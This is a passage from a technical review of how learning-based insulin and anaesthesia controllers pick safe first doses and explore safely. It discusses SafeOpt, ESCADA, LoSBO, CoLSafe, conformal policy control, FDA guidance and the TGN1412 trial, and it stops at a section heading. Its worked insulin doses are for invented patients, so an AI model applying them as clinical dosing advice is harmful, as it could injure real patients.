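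In another project in the review, an engineer tested a fluid controller on 100 versions of a model of patients with low blood volume, varying the strength of their reflexes and other responses. The engineer acknowledged that the model left out urine production, which affects how much fluid stays in the body. Finding no failures in the 100 versions would justify a 3 percent bound for real patients only if those responses vary among patients as they did in the model and urine production makes little difference over the period of the test.

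How much evidence a model needs depends on its purpose. A rough model may be good enough for comparing early designs, but not for deciding which patients may use the device. The FDA expects that the model used to evaluate a controller will generally differ from the one used to design it, and the evaluation model may represent more of the body and more clinical events. If the same equations are used for both, a mistake in them will affect the controller and the test in the same way, so the test will not reveal it.

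### Safety on patients the controller has not seen

Kwon and colleagues found that trained policies often broke their safety limits on new virtual patients. Their study covered three forms of treatment (type 1 diabetes with a pump, and type 2 with and without one) and three age groups. For each of the nine combinations, they trained eight safe-learning algorithms on a single virtual patient, then tested the finished policies on nine others, whose insulin sensitivity and absorption differed. The policies recommended mealtime doses, correction doses and food, while the background insulin stayed at a level based on body weight.

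Seven of the eight algorithms kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 83 to 89 percent of the time in the patients they had trained on. In the new patients, this fell to between 74 and 78 percent, a drop of 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points. Kwon and colleagues had aimed for at least 80 percent of the time in range and a score below 5 on a risk index that rises as glucose moves away from normal in either direction. On average, all seven algorithms met both targets in the training patients but missed both in the new ones. The eighth kept glucose in range only 37 percent of the time in the training patients and 39 percent in the new ones.

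This result is unsurprising, because after one failure-free test on one patient, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate in others is still 95 percent. Training on one patient is also a harsh test, which Kwon and colleagues chose to represent the shortage of patient data in practice. Training on 100 varied patients would probably reduce the loss, though the study does not show by how much. The test runs also lasted seven simulated days, compared with one in training, which may explain some of the loss. The results are still evidence against justifying a starting setting by an algorithm's safety record in training.

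Kwon and colleagues then added a *shield*, a separate program that checks recommendations before they take effect. It forecasts glucose for each combination of the policy's preferred doses and possible meals, and penalises any option that would take glucose below 80 mg/dL. The 10 mg/dL between this threshold and the actual floor of 70 allows for forecasting errors. If there is a given probability that the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL, any option the shield permits has at least that probability of keeping glucose at or above 70.

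In type 1 diabetes, six of the eight algorithms met both targets on the new patients with the shield. Time in range rose by up to 14 points in type 2 diabetes with a pump. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made control worse than no shield. Large corrections for high glucose overshot, the rules then recommended food for the resulting low glucose, and glucose rose again.

The proof does not fully describe the shield that Kwon and colleagues ran. Their program makes a penalised option less likely but does not forbid it. They also switch off the forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors there caused repeated unnecessary corrections. The policy therefore has no forecast check when glucose is about to cross the floor or already has. Below 60, a simple rule takes over, blocking insulin and giving sugar.

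The forecasting model adapts to each person by fitting weights to their recent glucose and insulin history, but a new patient does not yet have this history on the pump. The first dose therefore still depends on what the designer assumed about patients in general, even though a shield may protect later doses well.

### Cautious priors

A *prior* assigns a probability to each possible value of the hidden condition before there is any data from the patient. With a prior, the designer can choose a starting dose that harms few patients without planning for every conceivable extreme.

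The invented patients' glucose again starts at 250 mg/dL and must not fall below 70, but their sensitivity now varies continuously. Its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a median sensitivity of 40 mg/dL per unit and a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale. About 95 percent of patients have sensitivities between 22 and 72. A dose of 2.75 units keeps 95 percent of patients from falling below 70 mg/dL. To protect 99.9 percent, the designer has to lower the dose to 1.78 units, which is safe up to a sensitivity of 101.

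But the answer depends on the part of the curve with the least data. If the true standard deviation is 0.4, 1.78 units would harm about 1 percent of patients, ten times the share the designer claimed. Records from 20 patients that gave an estimate of 0.3 could not rule out 0.4 at the usual 95 percent confidence. They would be even weaker evidence on whether the bell curve has the right shape at its far end, where a small group of patients may be extremely sensitive because of a kidney disorder or a hormone deficiency.

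A cautious designer can assume a wider spread among patients than the data suggest. This lowers the first dose further, and the controller then needs more data to rule out that a patient is an extreme case.

The 99.9 percent is also an average over patients, so a dose of 1.78 units is safe for every patient only if the designer excludes those with a sensitivity above 101. The designer should then say that the guarantee does not cover one patient in 1,000 and explain how the clinic will recognise that patient.

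The designer also has to choose whether to be more cautious about overdose or about high glucose. A prior that gives more weight to sensitive patients guards against overdose, but at 1.78 units a patient with a sensitivity of 20 settles at 214 mg/dL, above the ceiling of 200 in the earlier example. The designer therefore needs to consider both ends of the curve.

### Established practice, and the first dose of a new drug

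A controller can also start with the dose that a clinician would have chosen. Insulin pumps, for instance, usually start with a dose based on body weight or the patient's previous doses. An advantage is that doctors have already seen the results of such doses in many patients, including effects that no model captures.

However, clinical experience with a dose also reflects how clinicians gave it. The FDA uses the example of a study in which staff adjust an infusion once an hour from a fixed table, and a controller that applies the same table more often. Suppose the table adds 0.1 units per hour to the insulin rate whenever glucose is high. In an hour of high glucose, a nurse who checks hourly raises the rate by 0.1, while a program that checks every five minutes raises it by 1.2, long before the first increase has had its full effect. The FDA asks manufacturers to identify such differences,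 and to say where current care relies on a full assessment of the patient but the device would use a single measurement. An anaesthetist who gives a standard dose to a frail patient watches the patient's colour, breathing and blood pressure, and will stop early if something looks wrong.

When nobody has ever taken a drug, there is no practice to copy, so developers use fixed procedures to choose the first dose. The FDA's 2005 guidance on starting doses for healthy volunteers begins with the highest dose that caused no harmful effects in animals. The developer converts this to a human dose, usually by body surface area, using the most appropriate animal species, and then divides it by a safety factor, which is 10 by default. The FDA recommends a larger factor when, for example, harm rises steeply with the dose, is irreversible, or has no warning signs that doctors could monitor.

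In March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells. The highest dose that did not harm monkeys was 50 mg/kg, which converts to about 16 mg/kg in people. Dividing by the safety factor of 10 would have allowed 1.6 mg/kg, but the company chose 0.1 mg/kg, 16 times lower. Within hours all six men had a violent immune reaction, and they later developed organ failure, though all survived. Staff had dosed them about ten minutes apart, too close together to see the first man's reaction before dosing the others. Researchers later traced the difference between the species to a type of immune cell that carries the antibody's target in humans but not in the monkeys.

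The safety margin was large, but it was applied to a number that had little bearing on the human response. No fixed factor can make up for a test population that lacks the mechanism of harm. The same gap exists between a simulator and its future patients, and the diabetes simulator has the same role as the animal tests that failed here.

The European Medicines Agency responded in 2007 with a guideline on first-in-human trials, which it revised in 2017. For high-risk drugs, the guideline recommended that developers also calculate the *minimal anticipated biological effect level*, the lowest dose at which they expect any effect in people. They estimate it from evidence such as the drug's action on human cells and the share of target molecules the drug would occupy. If this dose differs from the one based on animal toxicity, the guideline said developers should normally use the lower. It also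 advised leaving an adequate interval between dosing each of the first volunteers.

A starting dose with a small but measurable effect also suits a learning controller, because the controller learns from the response. The precedent of drug trials in healthy volunteers is less helpful on underdosing. A healthy volunteer who gets too little of a new drug loses nothing, whereas a person with type 1 diabetes or a patient about to have surgery needs the drug to work.

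### What regulators ask for

The FDA's closed-loop guidance, which covers insulin pumps and anaesthesia systems among other devices, makes recommendations, and manufacturers may meet the underlying legal requirements in another way. The agency asks manufacturers to show that a device meets its specifications in normal and foreseeable worst-case conditions, including differences between patients and changes within one patient. It does not set a failure rate or a number of virtual patients. For a device with adjustable settings, the evidence can include an analysis of all combinations of those settings. A starting setting that works only when the other settings are at their usual values would not pass that analysis.

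The FDA also recommends *entrance criteria*, requirements that must be met before automatic dosing begins, so that the algorithm has enough information about the patient. For a learning controller, these criteria could exclude some hidden conditions before the first dose, much as a laboratory test did in the three-patient example. The agency suggests limits on the dose, how fast it changes, and the total delivered, with an allowance for drug that has not yet taken effect.

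A *fallback* is the mode that a device enters when it detects a fault. The manufacturer has to make sure that the user can take over safely, allowing for the time they need to notice and react. In the FDA's example, a sensor disconnects and the pump alerts the user but continues at a predetermined rate. That rate has to be safe without feedback, in a patient who may already have a good deal of the drug in the body. The starting setting does not automatically qualify as a fallback, because the designer justified it for a patient who had not yet received any drug from the controller. The FDA therefore wants the display to show how much the device has already delivered and why it changed mode.

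The guidance offers little specific design advice on machine learning. The agency asks manufacturers to describe the model and its training, explain how the development and test populations represent the intended patients, and discuss their plans with the agency in advance. A policy trained on one patient per group, like those of Kwon and colleagues, would be hard to defend by that standard.

Later changes to the algorithm come under a different document, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; current edition 2025). A significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application. Since December 2022, however, US law has allowed manufacturers to get a plan of future changes authorised with the device and then make those changes without applying again. In both editions, the plan has three parts: a description of each change,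 the methods for developing and testing it, including what results count as a pass, and an assessment of the benefits and risks.

The FDA will consider plans in which software makes changes automatically, and suggests setting boundaries, or "guardrails", for those changes. The manufacturer has to say how often changes will occur and whether every device will get the same ones. If devices will adapt differently to individual patients, the plan should describe the local factors that justify this. For a dosing controller, the guardrails could be limits on how far it may adjust its own gain or dose cap. The manufacturer would then need evidence for every setting within the guardrails, in the patients for whom the controller might use it, which is a much larger task than justifying one starting setting.

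It is less clear when a learning controller's ordinary operation counts as a change to the device. A controller that re-estimates insulin sensitivity every day with a fixed formula is arguably doing what the FDA authorised it to do, whereas one that retrains its policy on new data is modifying the algorithm. Controllers that adjust their own dose limits fall between the two, and a manufacturer would be wise to ask the FDA about them early.

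Authorisation also depends on following the plan. If a manufacturer makes a planned change but skips the agreed tests, it will probably need a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the 2025 edition of the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding this. To account for patient variability, the FDA asks for test data that represent the intended users, are independent of the training data, and generally come from different sites. The law also lets the FDA require manufacturers to notify users if a device does not work as intended under its plan.

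### The cost of too much caution

Every method so far gives the designer a reason to lower the first dose, and together these reductions can make it lower than anyone intended. Suppose the worst-case calculation allows 3 units. A pharmacologist halves the dose because the patients in the published data may not be typical, an engineer halves it again to allow for model errors, and a hospital committee halves it once more, leaving 0.375 units. At that dose, glucose in the least sensitive patient falls only from 250 to about 243 mg/dL, which is still far above the ceiling.

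The low dose also slows learning. Distinguishing a sensitivity of 20 from one of 40 would take about 20 repetitions of the low dose, but only one dose of 3 units. If each dose takes four hours to settle, the repetitions take more than three days instead of four hours. During that time, a patient with type 1 diabetes might lose confidence in the pump and inject extra insulin by hand. Unless the patient enters that dose, the controller will attribute the fall in glucose to its own insulin and overestimate the patient's sensitivity.

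Critics of heavy caution can also point out that patients without an effective controller still get doses set by busy staff or by their own calculations, and that these doses are also sometimes too high or too low. The FDA recognises this when it lists more consistent dosing and fewer dosing errors among the possible benefits of automation, and it asks manufacturers to present benefits as well as risks.

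One argument for a cautious starting setting is that underdosing is easier to correct than overdosing, because a pump can add insulin later but cannot remove it. If glucose is only moderately high and the cautious period is short, the patient loses some hours of good control but avoids a possible emergency. This argument is strong for insulin over a few hours, but it weakens with each day the controller stays at its starting setting, and it hardly applies to anaesthesia.

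A designer can accept the asymmetry and still limit how long undertreatment lasts by setting a deadline for bringing glucose below the ceiling. The controller could sound an alarm if it cannot meet the deadline within its dose limit. The FDA recommends a similar warning when a device has been delivering at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target. The cause may be a blocked tube, an infection or simply insulin resistance, and raising the dose limit is the right response only in the last case.

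## Trying new settings without leaving the safe range

A patient who takes the starting dose of 3 units and settles at 130 mg/dL could safely take more, but the safe limit is still unknown. The controller can find it only by giving slightly larger doses and measuring the result. Many published methods for doing this build on SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. SafeOpt starts with at least one setting that the designer already knows is safe. It also assumes that the hidden condition stays the same from one trial to the next. If the condition changes, outdated readings could lead the algorithm to treat harmful doses as safe.

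### How SafeOpt picks the next trial

SafeOpt repeats four steps. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes them in detail, then criticises how people use them. For insulin, the quantity to protect is the margin, the final glucose minus 70. At 3 units, the example patient's margin is 60.

The program first fits a model of how the margin depends on the dose. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to all the smooth curves that the margin might follow and so gives a mean prediction $\mu(d)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(d)$ for every dose $d$. After a single measured margin $m$ at dose $d_1$, and with a prior guess of zero for the margin everywhere, a common version gives

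$$\mu(d)=\rho\,\frac{v}{v+r^2}\,m,\qquad \sigma^2(d)=v\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{v}{v+r^2}\right),\qquad \rho=e^{-(d-d_1)^2/2w^2}$$

Here $v$ is the variance of the prior guess and $r$ is the standard deviation of the measurement error. The similarity $\rho$ is 1 at the tried dose and falls with distance from it at a rate set by the length scale $w$. Suppose the designer picks a prior standard deviation of 100 mg/dL, a measurement error of 5 mg/dL and a length scale of 3 units. The model predicts a margin of about 60 mg/dL at 3 units, with a standard deviation of 5. At 4 units it predicts about 57, but with a standard deviation of 33, because nobody has tried that dose.

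Next, the program computes a lower confidence bound for each dose, $l(d)=\mu(d)-\beta\,\sigma(d)$, and an upper bound, $u(d)=\mu(d)+\beta\,\sigma(d)$. The multiplier $\beta$ must be large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true curve lies between the bounds at every dose and after every trial. With $\beta=2$, the lower bound is about 50 at 3 units and about −9 at 4 units.

The third step enlarges the safe set. A new dose $d'$ joins if some dose $d$ already in the set satisfies

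$$l(d)-L\,|d'-d|\;\geq\;0$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant, the most that the outcome can change per unit of dose. In the invented example with three possible sensitivities, $L$ is 60 mg/dL per unit, the sensitivity of the most sensitive patient. A margin of at least 50 at 3 units therefore guarantees that the margin is still positive 50/60 of a unit further on, and the program admits doses up to 3.83 units. A version that Berkenkamp and colleagues proposed for robots drops $L$ and admits any setting whose own lower bound is above the limit. With the numbers above, it would admit doses up to about 3.87.

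Finally, the program decides which admitted dose to try. It considers two groups within the safe set $S$:

$$M=\{d\in S:\; u_f(d)\geq \max_{s\in S} l_f(s)\},\qquad G=\{d\in S:\; u(d)-L\,|d'-d|\geq 0 \text{ for some } d'\notin S\}$$

$M$ holds the doses that might still turn out to be the best, judged by upper and lower bounds $u_f$ and $l_f$ on performance. $G$ holds the doses from which a favourable reading would add at least one new dose to the safe set. The program tries the dose in $M$ or $G$ with the widest gap between its bounds, updates the model and repeats. It therefore switches between improving the dose and enlarging the safe set according to which currently involves more uncertainty, rather than on a fixed schedule.

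The original SafeOpt used one function to measure both performance and safety. That does not suit insulin, because each unit that brings a high glucose closer to normal also reduces the margin above 70. A dosing program needs separate models for performance and safety, as in the versions by Berkenkamp and colleagues.

### From 3 units towards 4.5

Suppose now that the patient has a sensitivity of 40, so that glucose settles at $250-40d$ and the true limit is 4.5 units. The controller knows only that $L$ is 60 and that no reading is wrong by more than 10 mg/dL. Every trial begins at a glucose of 250. After a dose $d$ with reading $y$, the controller may go up to

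$$d+\frac{(y-10)-70}{60}$$

If the readings happen to be exact, the first four trials go as follows.

| Trial | Dose (units) | Reading (mg/dL) | Lowest possible glucose | Largest dose now permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 130.0 | 120.0 | 3.83 |
| 2 | 3.83 | 96.7 | 86.7 | 4.11 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 85.6 | 75.6 | 4.20 |
| 4 | 4.20 | 81.9 | 71.9 | 4.23 |

Each trial closes two thirds of the remaining gap to 4.25 units, and with exact readings the controller never exceeds that dose. At 4.25 units the reading is 80, which could mean a true glucose of 70, so the controller leaves the last quarter of a unit below 4.5 unused to allow for measurement error. A reading slightly too high would take the controller past 4.25, but never past 4.5 as long as the error stays within 10.

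Setting $L$ too high slows the search without changing where it ends. A value of 30 would be too low, because the controller could then give 4.67 units after the first reading, which would lower this patient's glucose to 63 mg/dL. A valid $L$ has to cover the most sensitive patient who might be on the pump, so it depends on the same list of hidden conditions as the starting dose.

The rule also takes longer to find a good dose for some patients than for others. A patient with a sensitivity of 60 has a reading of about 70 after the first dose and correctly stays at 3 units. A patient with a sensitivity of 20 could take 9 units and, with exact readings, would approach 8.5, but would need eight trials to get within a quarter of a unit of it. The middle patient gets that close to 4.25 units in two trials. If each trial is one dinner, the most resistant patient waits more than a week for a good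 dose.

In practice, trials will not all start at 250. If the controller gave its newly permitted 4.11 units on an evening when glucose started at 220, the patient would end at 56. A usable method therefore has to choose each dose based on the observed starting glucose and meal size.

### Learning a mealtime dose

Krishnamoorthy and Doyle replace SafeOpt's explicit safe set with a penalty. Their program looks for the dose that minimises

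$$\alpha(d)-\tau\,\ln\left[\mu(d)-\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(d)\right]$$

The first term can be any standard measure of how promising a dose looks, with lower values more promising. The expression in brackets is the lower confidence bound on the safety margin. As this bound approaches zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity and the penalty grows without limit, so the program never picks a dose whose bound is zero or negative. Optimisation researchers call this an interior-point method because the search stays inside the boundary. The small number $\tau$ sets how far from the boundary the penalty starts to matter.

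They tested the method on ten virtual adults in the UVA/Padova simulator. Each patient ate the same 80-gram carbohydrate meal 15 times, and the program chose a dose between 0 and 20 units, starting at 0.5. The safety margin was the lowest sensor reading after the meal's peak, minus 70. The performance measure was the sum of penalties for high and low glucose over six hours. The program found the best dose within five meals for every patient. For the one patient the paper shows in detail, this was about 6 units, or 12 times the starting dose. Sensor noise took some readings below 70, but the simulated blood glucose never fell that far.

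Two other ways of handling the constraint did worse. One common method multiplies the attractiveness of each dose by the probability that it is safe, and tried doses that Krishnamoorthy and Doyle say would have killed a real patient. Another used logarithmic penalties, as the new method does, but applied them to the mean prediction instead of the lower confidence bound, and caused severe low glucose on its second dose. The SafeOpt-type method of Berkenkamp and colleagues learned the best dose without violating the constraint and performed much like the new method. The lower confidence bound therefore protected the virtual patients, and the choice between a penalty and a safe set made little difference.

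The program used no model of the patient, but it assumed that 0.5 units was safe and that the Gaussian process gave valid bounds. In the proof, valid bounds require a known noise level and a known limit on how sharply the response can bend. The simulator also supplied a suitable background insulin rate for each patient, whereas on a real pump someone has to set that rate correctly before the mealtime search begins. The method failed in none of the ten patients, but the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the share of patients it would harm is still about 26 percent.

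The follow-up study, *Personalized Dose Guidance using Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Krishnamoorthy and Doyle, 2022), tested conditions closer to ordinary life by giving ten virtual adults three meals a day of randomly varying size for three weeks. The program observed the meal size and current glucose before choosing each dose. If it could not certify any dose as safe for that combination, it returned to a starting dose that the designer had to know was safe for every combination. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle again suggest a dose of zero as an example.

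Glucose fell just below 70 five times in 630 meals (under 1%) and never fell below 54, the paper's threshold for a severe low. All five lows occurred in two of the ten patients, so the average over meals understates the risk for those two. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle also report success on 50 virtual patients from a second simulator, but they give no figures.

### Aiming for a target between two limits

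Many drugs are given to keep a measurement near a target. Glucose, sodium and blood pressure all do harm when they are too high or too low. *ESCADA* (Demirel, Celik and Tekin, 2021) presents an algorithm for this case. A new dose enters the safe set if, starting from a dose already in the set, the lower bound on the measurement minus $L$ times the distance between the doses stays above the lower limit, and the upper bound plus $L$ times that distance stays below the upper limit. For glucose, the paper uses limits of 70 and 180 mg/dL and a target of 112.5 mg/dL.

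ESCADA uses fewer trials for exploration than SafeOpt. From the safe set, it keeps the doses whose range of plausible outcomes includes the target, and gives the one whose mean prediction is closest to it. It tries the most uncertain safe dose, to enlarge the set, only if no safe dose could plausibly reach the target. Demirel and colleagues object that SafeOpt wastes trials at the boundary of the safe set. The objection matters in dosing because a trial at that boundary can take a patient's glucose close to 70 mainly to learn whether a larger dose would be safe.

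The researchers tested the algorithm on 30 virtual patients: ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. Each patient had 30 meal situations, defined by 20 to 80 grams of carbohydrate and a starting glucose of 100 to 150, and received 15 successive doses for each. The first safe doses came from a standard dose calculator, a formula that uses the meal, the current glucose and a few numbers about the patient. In some runs, the calculator was sometimes wrong. For others, the researchers tuned it by hand to each patient until its doses were almost always safe.

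| Method | Below 70 mg/dL | Above 180 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned calculator alone | 6.1% | 14.3% |
| ESCADA's selection rule without the safe set | 1.75% | 4.9% |
| ESCADA starting from the untuned calculator | 0.31% | 1.5% |
| ESCADA starting from the tuned calculator | 0.07% | 0.2% |

The safe set prevented most of the low readings that the selection rule alone would have caused. But low glucose was more than four times as frequent when the starting doses came from the untuned calculator as when they came from the tuned one, because some of the doses assumed to be safe were not. ESCADA usually moved towards better doses afterwards, but its safety proof does not cover runs that start with unsafe doses. The tuned calculator by itself caused low glucose after only 0.21 percent of doses, so manual tuning accounts for much of the safety in the last row.

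When the 30 meals were rotated and the program could apply what it learned from one meal to the others, the rate of low glucose fell from 0.31 to 0.05 percent. Demirel and colleagues also tried the usual approach of turning the target into a score for the program to maximise. With no safe set, three reasonable scoring formulas led to low glucose after 6 to 29 percent of doses, compared with 0.1 percent for ESCADA's selection rule under the same conditions.

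ESCADA assumes more at the start than Krishnamoorthy and Doyle's program does. It needs safe doses for every combination of meal and starting glucose. These doses must keep glucose within both the upper and lower limits, so a dose of zero will often fail. ESCADA also needs the noise level, a known bound on how sharply the response can change, and a dose that reaches the target exactly in each situation. But it guards against high glucose as well as low.

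However, it measures safety with a single reading 150 minutes after the meal. Insulin under the skin is still acting then, and glucose could fall below 70 an hour later without counting as a violation. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle use the lowest reading over six hours, which is stricter, so the violation rates of the two methods are not comparable.

ESCADA also did better than a clinical dietitian, who saw 20 past meals for each of five virtual adults and then chose doses for 20 new meals. The dietitian did slightly worse than the calculator. This is weak evidence about clinical care, because she had only numbers from a simulator and could not ask the patients anything.

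### Whether the confidence bounds hold

All these guarantees depend on $\beta$. If $\beta$ makes the band around the predicted curve too narrow, the true response can lie outside it, and the program will treat harmful doses as safe. The theory gives a formula for $\beta$, but Fiedler and colleagues say that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced it with a rule of thumb, typically a constant of 2, 3 or 4.

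They generated 100 random smooth functions, drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each, and checked whether a band with $\beta=2$ contained the whole function. On average, the band missed part of the function in 27 percent of the data sets, but this rate varied enormously between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function. SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs with $\beta=2$, and in none with a valid $\beta$ and a permitted failure rate of 1 percent.

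Robot experiments using the constant have succeeded, and Fiedler and colleagues accept that it can be useful where an occasional failure is tolerable. A robotics team can adjust the constant after a crash, but in clinical dosing the failure that prompts the adjustment could be harm to a patient, which violates the constraint the constant was meant to protect.

The formula for the proper $\beta$ adds a term for noise to a bound on the function's "norm", which measures how large and irregular the curve is relative to the kind of curve the Gaussian process expects. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive the norm from what a practitioner knows about a realistic problem. For the test functions the norm was 10, so the valid $\beta$ was more than five times the usual constant of 2. Of the 10,000 runs, 1,338 became unsafe when they entered 2.5 instead. Entering a very large number to be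 safe can widen the band so much that the program never leaves its starting settings.

Few clinicians could say which length scale is right, and a poor choice could easily harm the patient with a sensitivity of 40. With a length scale of 3 units and $\beta=2$, the version of SafeOpt without $L$ admitted doses up to 3.87 after the first reading. With a length scale of 6 units, it would have admitted doses up to about 4.73 after the same reading, and at that dose this patient's glucose is 61.

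ESCADA's proof has the opposite problem. Its formula for the width of the band contains a factor of 300. At a permitted failure rate of 5 percent, the formula requires more than 230 standard deviations on each side by the fifteenth dose, even if the term that measures how much the data can reveal is only 1. With a band that wide, a program could never admit a new dose, whatever the readings were, so a working program has to use a narrower band, to which the proof doesn't apply.

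To fix this, Fiedler and colleagues propose that the Gaussian process no longer be used for safety. Their algorithm, LoSBO, admits new settings by the rule in the worked example, which takes the reading $y$ and subtracts the largest possible measurement error $E$ and $L$ times the distance. The result is a lower bound on the true outcome, because the outcome at the tried dose is at least $y-E$, and at any other dose it can be lower by at most $L$ times the distance. LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which of the admitted doses to try, but errors in it waste trials without endangering anyone.

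This is an improvement for dosing because $L$ has a meaning clinicians recognise. For insulin, it is the greatest fall in glucose that one unit could cause. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving $L$ from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge in each case whether the assumptions are reasonable. Estimating $L$ from trials on the patient is circular, since those trials would already have to be safe.

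The bound on measurement error is harder to justify for a glucose sensor, which is occasionally wrong by far more than its usual error. Suppose the patient in the example is at 4.25 units with a true glucose of 80, but the sensor reads 110. The rule then admits 4.75 units, which would lower the patient's glucose to 60. LoSBO never removes a setting from the safe set, so one bad reading admits that dose permanently. A larger $E$ protects against this but stops the search earlier, and a designer might prefer to require two agreeing readings before any increase. LoSBO also hasn't been proven to find the best safe setting, although it did well in the simulations.

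### Cheaper computation and a different guarantee

Gaussian processes also become slow as trials accumulate, because in the basic version the computing time grows with the cube of the number of trials. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby readings. Its algorithm, CoLSafe, otherwise follows SafeOpt closely. In a simulated robot-arm task with 410 trials, CoLSafe took 12.3 seconds to suggest the last setting, compared with about an hour for SafeOpt on the same laptop. On a real arm, it improved on the manufacturer's settings without a collision.

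The faster method needs a wider safety margin. Readings from nearby settings differ slightly from readings at the setting of interest, so the margin always includes $L$ times the averaging distance, however much data there is. An insulin controller that averaged readings from doses within half a unit, with an $L$ of 60 mg/dL per unit, would have to add 30 mg/dL to its margin. In the simulation, CoLSafe stopped expanding its safe set after about 60 trials, while SafeOpt continued and ended with a larger one. Faster computation would help little in a program that chooses a meal dose from 15 earlier meals. It would matter more in a small pump processor that learned from every meal, since a patient eating three meals a day passes 400 trials in under five months.

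A known safe start and a known $L$ are still necessary. Baumann and colleagues remark that $L$ can be approximated from data, but Fiedler and colleagues reject this step as circular when no unsafe trial is acceptable. For the first patient on a new controller, Fiedler and colleagues have the better argument. After hundreds of patients, a designer could reasonably estimate $L$ from their records, with an allowance for patients more sensitive than any in the records.

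A method from March 2026 avoids $L$ altogether. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a policy whose average harm is already below a tolerance chosen by the user, and with records of what happened under it. Someone then trains a more ambitious policy by any method. Before it runs, the program compares how often each policy would take each action, and caps the ratio at a number $b$:

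$$\pi_b(a)\;\propto\;\min\left(\pi_{\text{new}}(a),\; b\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a)\right)$$

The result is close to the safe policy when $b$ is small and becomes the new policy when $b$ is large. To estimate the harm for a given $b$, the program reweights the old records, counting an action more heavily if the capped policy would take it more often. It starts with a small $b$ and raises it step by step, stopping before the estimated harm exceeds the tolerance.

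Suppose the safe policy gives 3 units at 90 percent of meals and 4 units at 10 percent, while the new policy gives 3 units at 20 percent and 4 units at 80 percent. The records show low glucose after none of the 3-unit doses and 4 percent of the 4-unit doses, so the new policy would cause low glucose at 3.2 percent of meals. With a tolerance of 2 percent, the program sets $b$ to 2, and the resulting policy gives each dose half the time. In practice $b$ would be somewhat lower, because the method also allows for the worst possible outcome in the next case. If all records count equally, this allowance is $1/(n+1)$ for $n$ records, so a tolerance of 1 percent requires at least 99 records even if none shows harm.

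The method makes no assumption about how smoothly patients respond, which is an advantage given the criticism of SafeOpt. But it needs a starting policy that sometimes takes the actions being considered. A controller that always gives 3 units produces no evidence about giving 4, so it would have to vary its doses deliberately, within limits that the designer has justified separately.

The guarantee is also an average over cases. Prinster and colleagues say it is useful for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but less informative about a particular action in a particular case. If the low glucose in the example always occurs in the same very sensitive patients, the policy meets its 2 percent tolerance while repeatedly harming them. The guarantee also depends on the mix of cases staying stable, and its proof uses exact weights that the program can only approximate.

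None of the experiments involved dosing. In a synthetic test modelled on the design of biological molecules, the share of unusable designs rose above 80 percent without the cap. Moderate control gave slightly better designs than no control, because the program wasted fewer attempts. But this happened at tolerances above 60 percent, so it is weak evidence for what would happen at 1 percent or less, where a clinician would want to operate.

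### Safe settings that the controller cannot reach

SafeOpt can miss good settings even when all its assumptions hold. Suppose an unsafe dose lies between the doses tried so far and a better safe dose. A margin large enough to cover the distance to the better dose would also cover the shorter distance to the unsafe one, so the rule would admit both. With a valid $L$ and valid bounds, the rule cannot admit an unsafe dose, so the safe set never expands to include the better one.

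When a controller sets only a single dose of one drug, the safe doses usually form one unbroken range, because more insulin, for example, lowers glucose further. Gaps can appear when the controller has several settings. For example, a patient might need 0.4 to 0.6 units of insulin per hour from a pump that gives correction doses every two or four hours. The safe doses are then 0.8 to 1.2 units at two-hour intervals and 1.6 to 2.4 units at four-hour intervals. A controller that starts with 1 unit every two hours cannot safely get to 2 units every four hours, although both deliver the same amount of insulin over time. Changing the dose first would give the patient twice the right amount, and changing the interval first would give half. Changing both at once does not help, because a margin large enough to allow the new combination would also allow 2 units every two hours, which is closer to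 the starting settings and is an overdose.

Very narrow connections between safe regions also block the search. Demirel and colleagues prove that ESCADA's total distance from the target stays within a known bound only if a "safe path" exists, meaning every dose between a starting dose and the best one keeps the measurement inside both limits with some margin. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle define their aim as the best dose reachable from the starting point, and CoLSafe's proof has the same restriction. The "optimum" reported for such an algorithm may therefore be only the best setting in the region where it began.

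The simplest remedy is to start with more than one safe setting. SafeOpt accepts any number of them, so if the designer can justify in advance that 2 units every four hours is safe, the controller can explore around that setting as well as the original one. Conformal policy control can also use distant settings if the safe policy has already used them often enough to leave records.

Some extensions of SafeOpt search for separate safe regions. One of them, which Fiedler and colleagues mention, tries settings not yet certified as safe and relies on a backup controller to take over before the system crosses a limit. That can work for a robot arm, which can stop or reverse within a fraction of a second. An insulin pump cannot undo a dose, so its backup would have to be something like a person ready to give the patient sugar.

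## Identifying the patient's condition before changing policy

SafeOpt raises a dose in small steps because the kind of patient being treated is unknown. If patients come in only a few kinds, the controller can identify the kind and go straight to a dose that earlier trials showed to be safe for it. In the three-patient example, a controller that has identified a sensitivity of 20 mg/dL per unit can give 9 units at once, whereas the step-by-step rule needed eight trials to get near 8.5. But 9 units would kill a patient whose sensitivity is 60, so the controller needs a strict rule for when to act on an identification. Baumann and Schön provide such a rule for their pendulum, whose hidden condition is the weight on the tip of the pole.

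### From an indirect measurement to a decision

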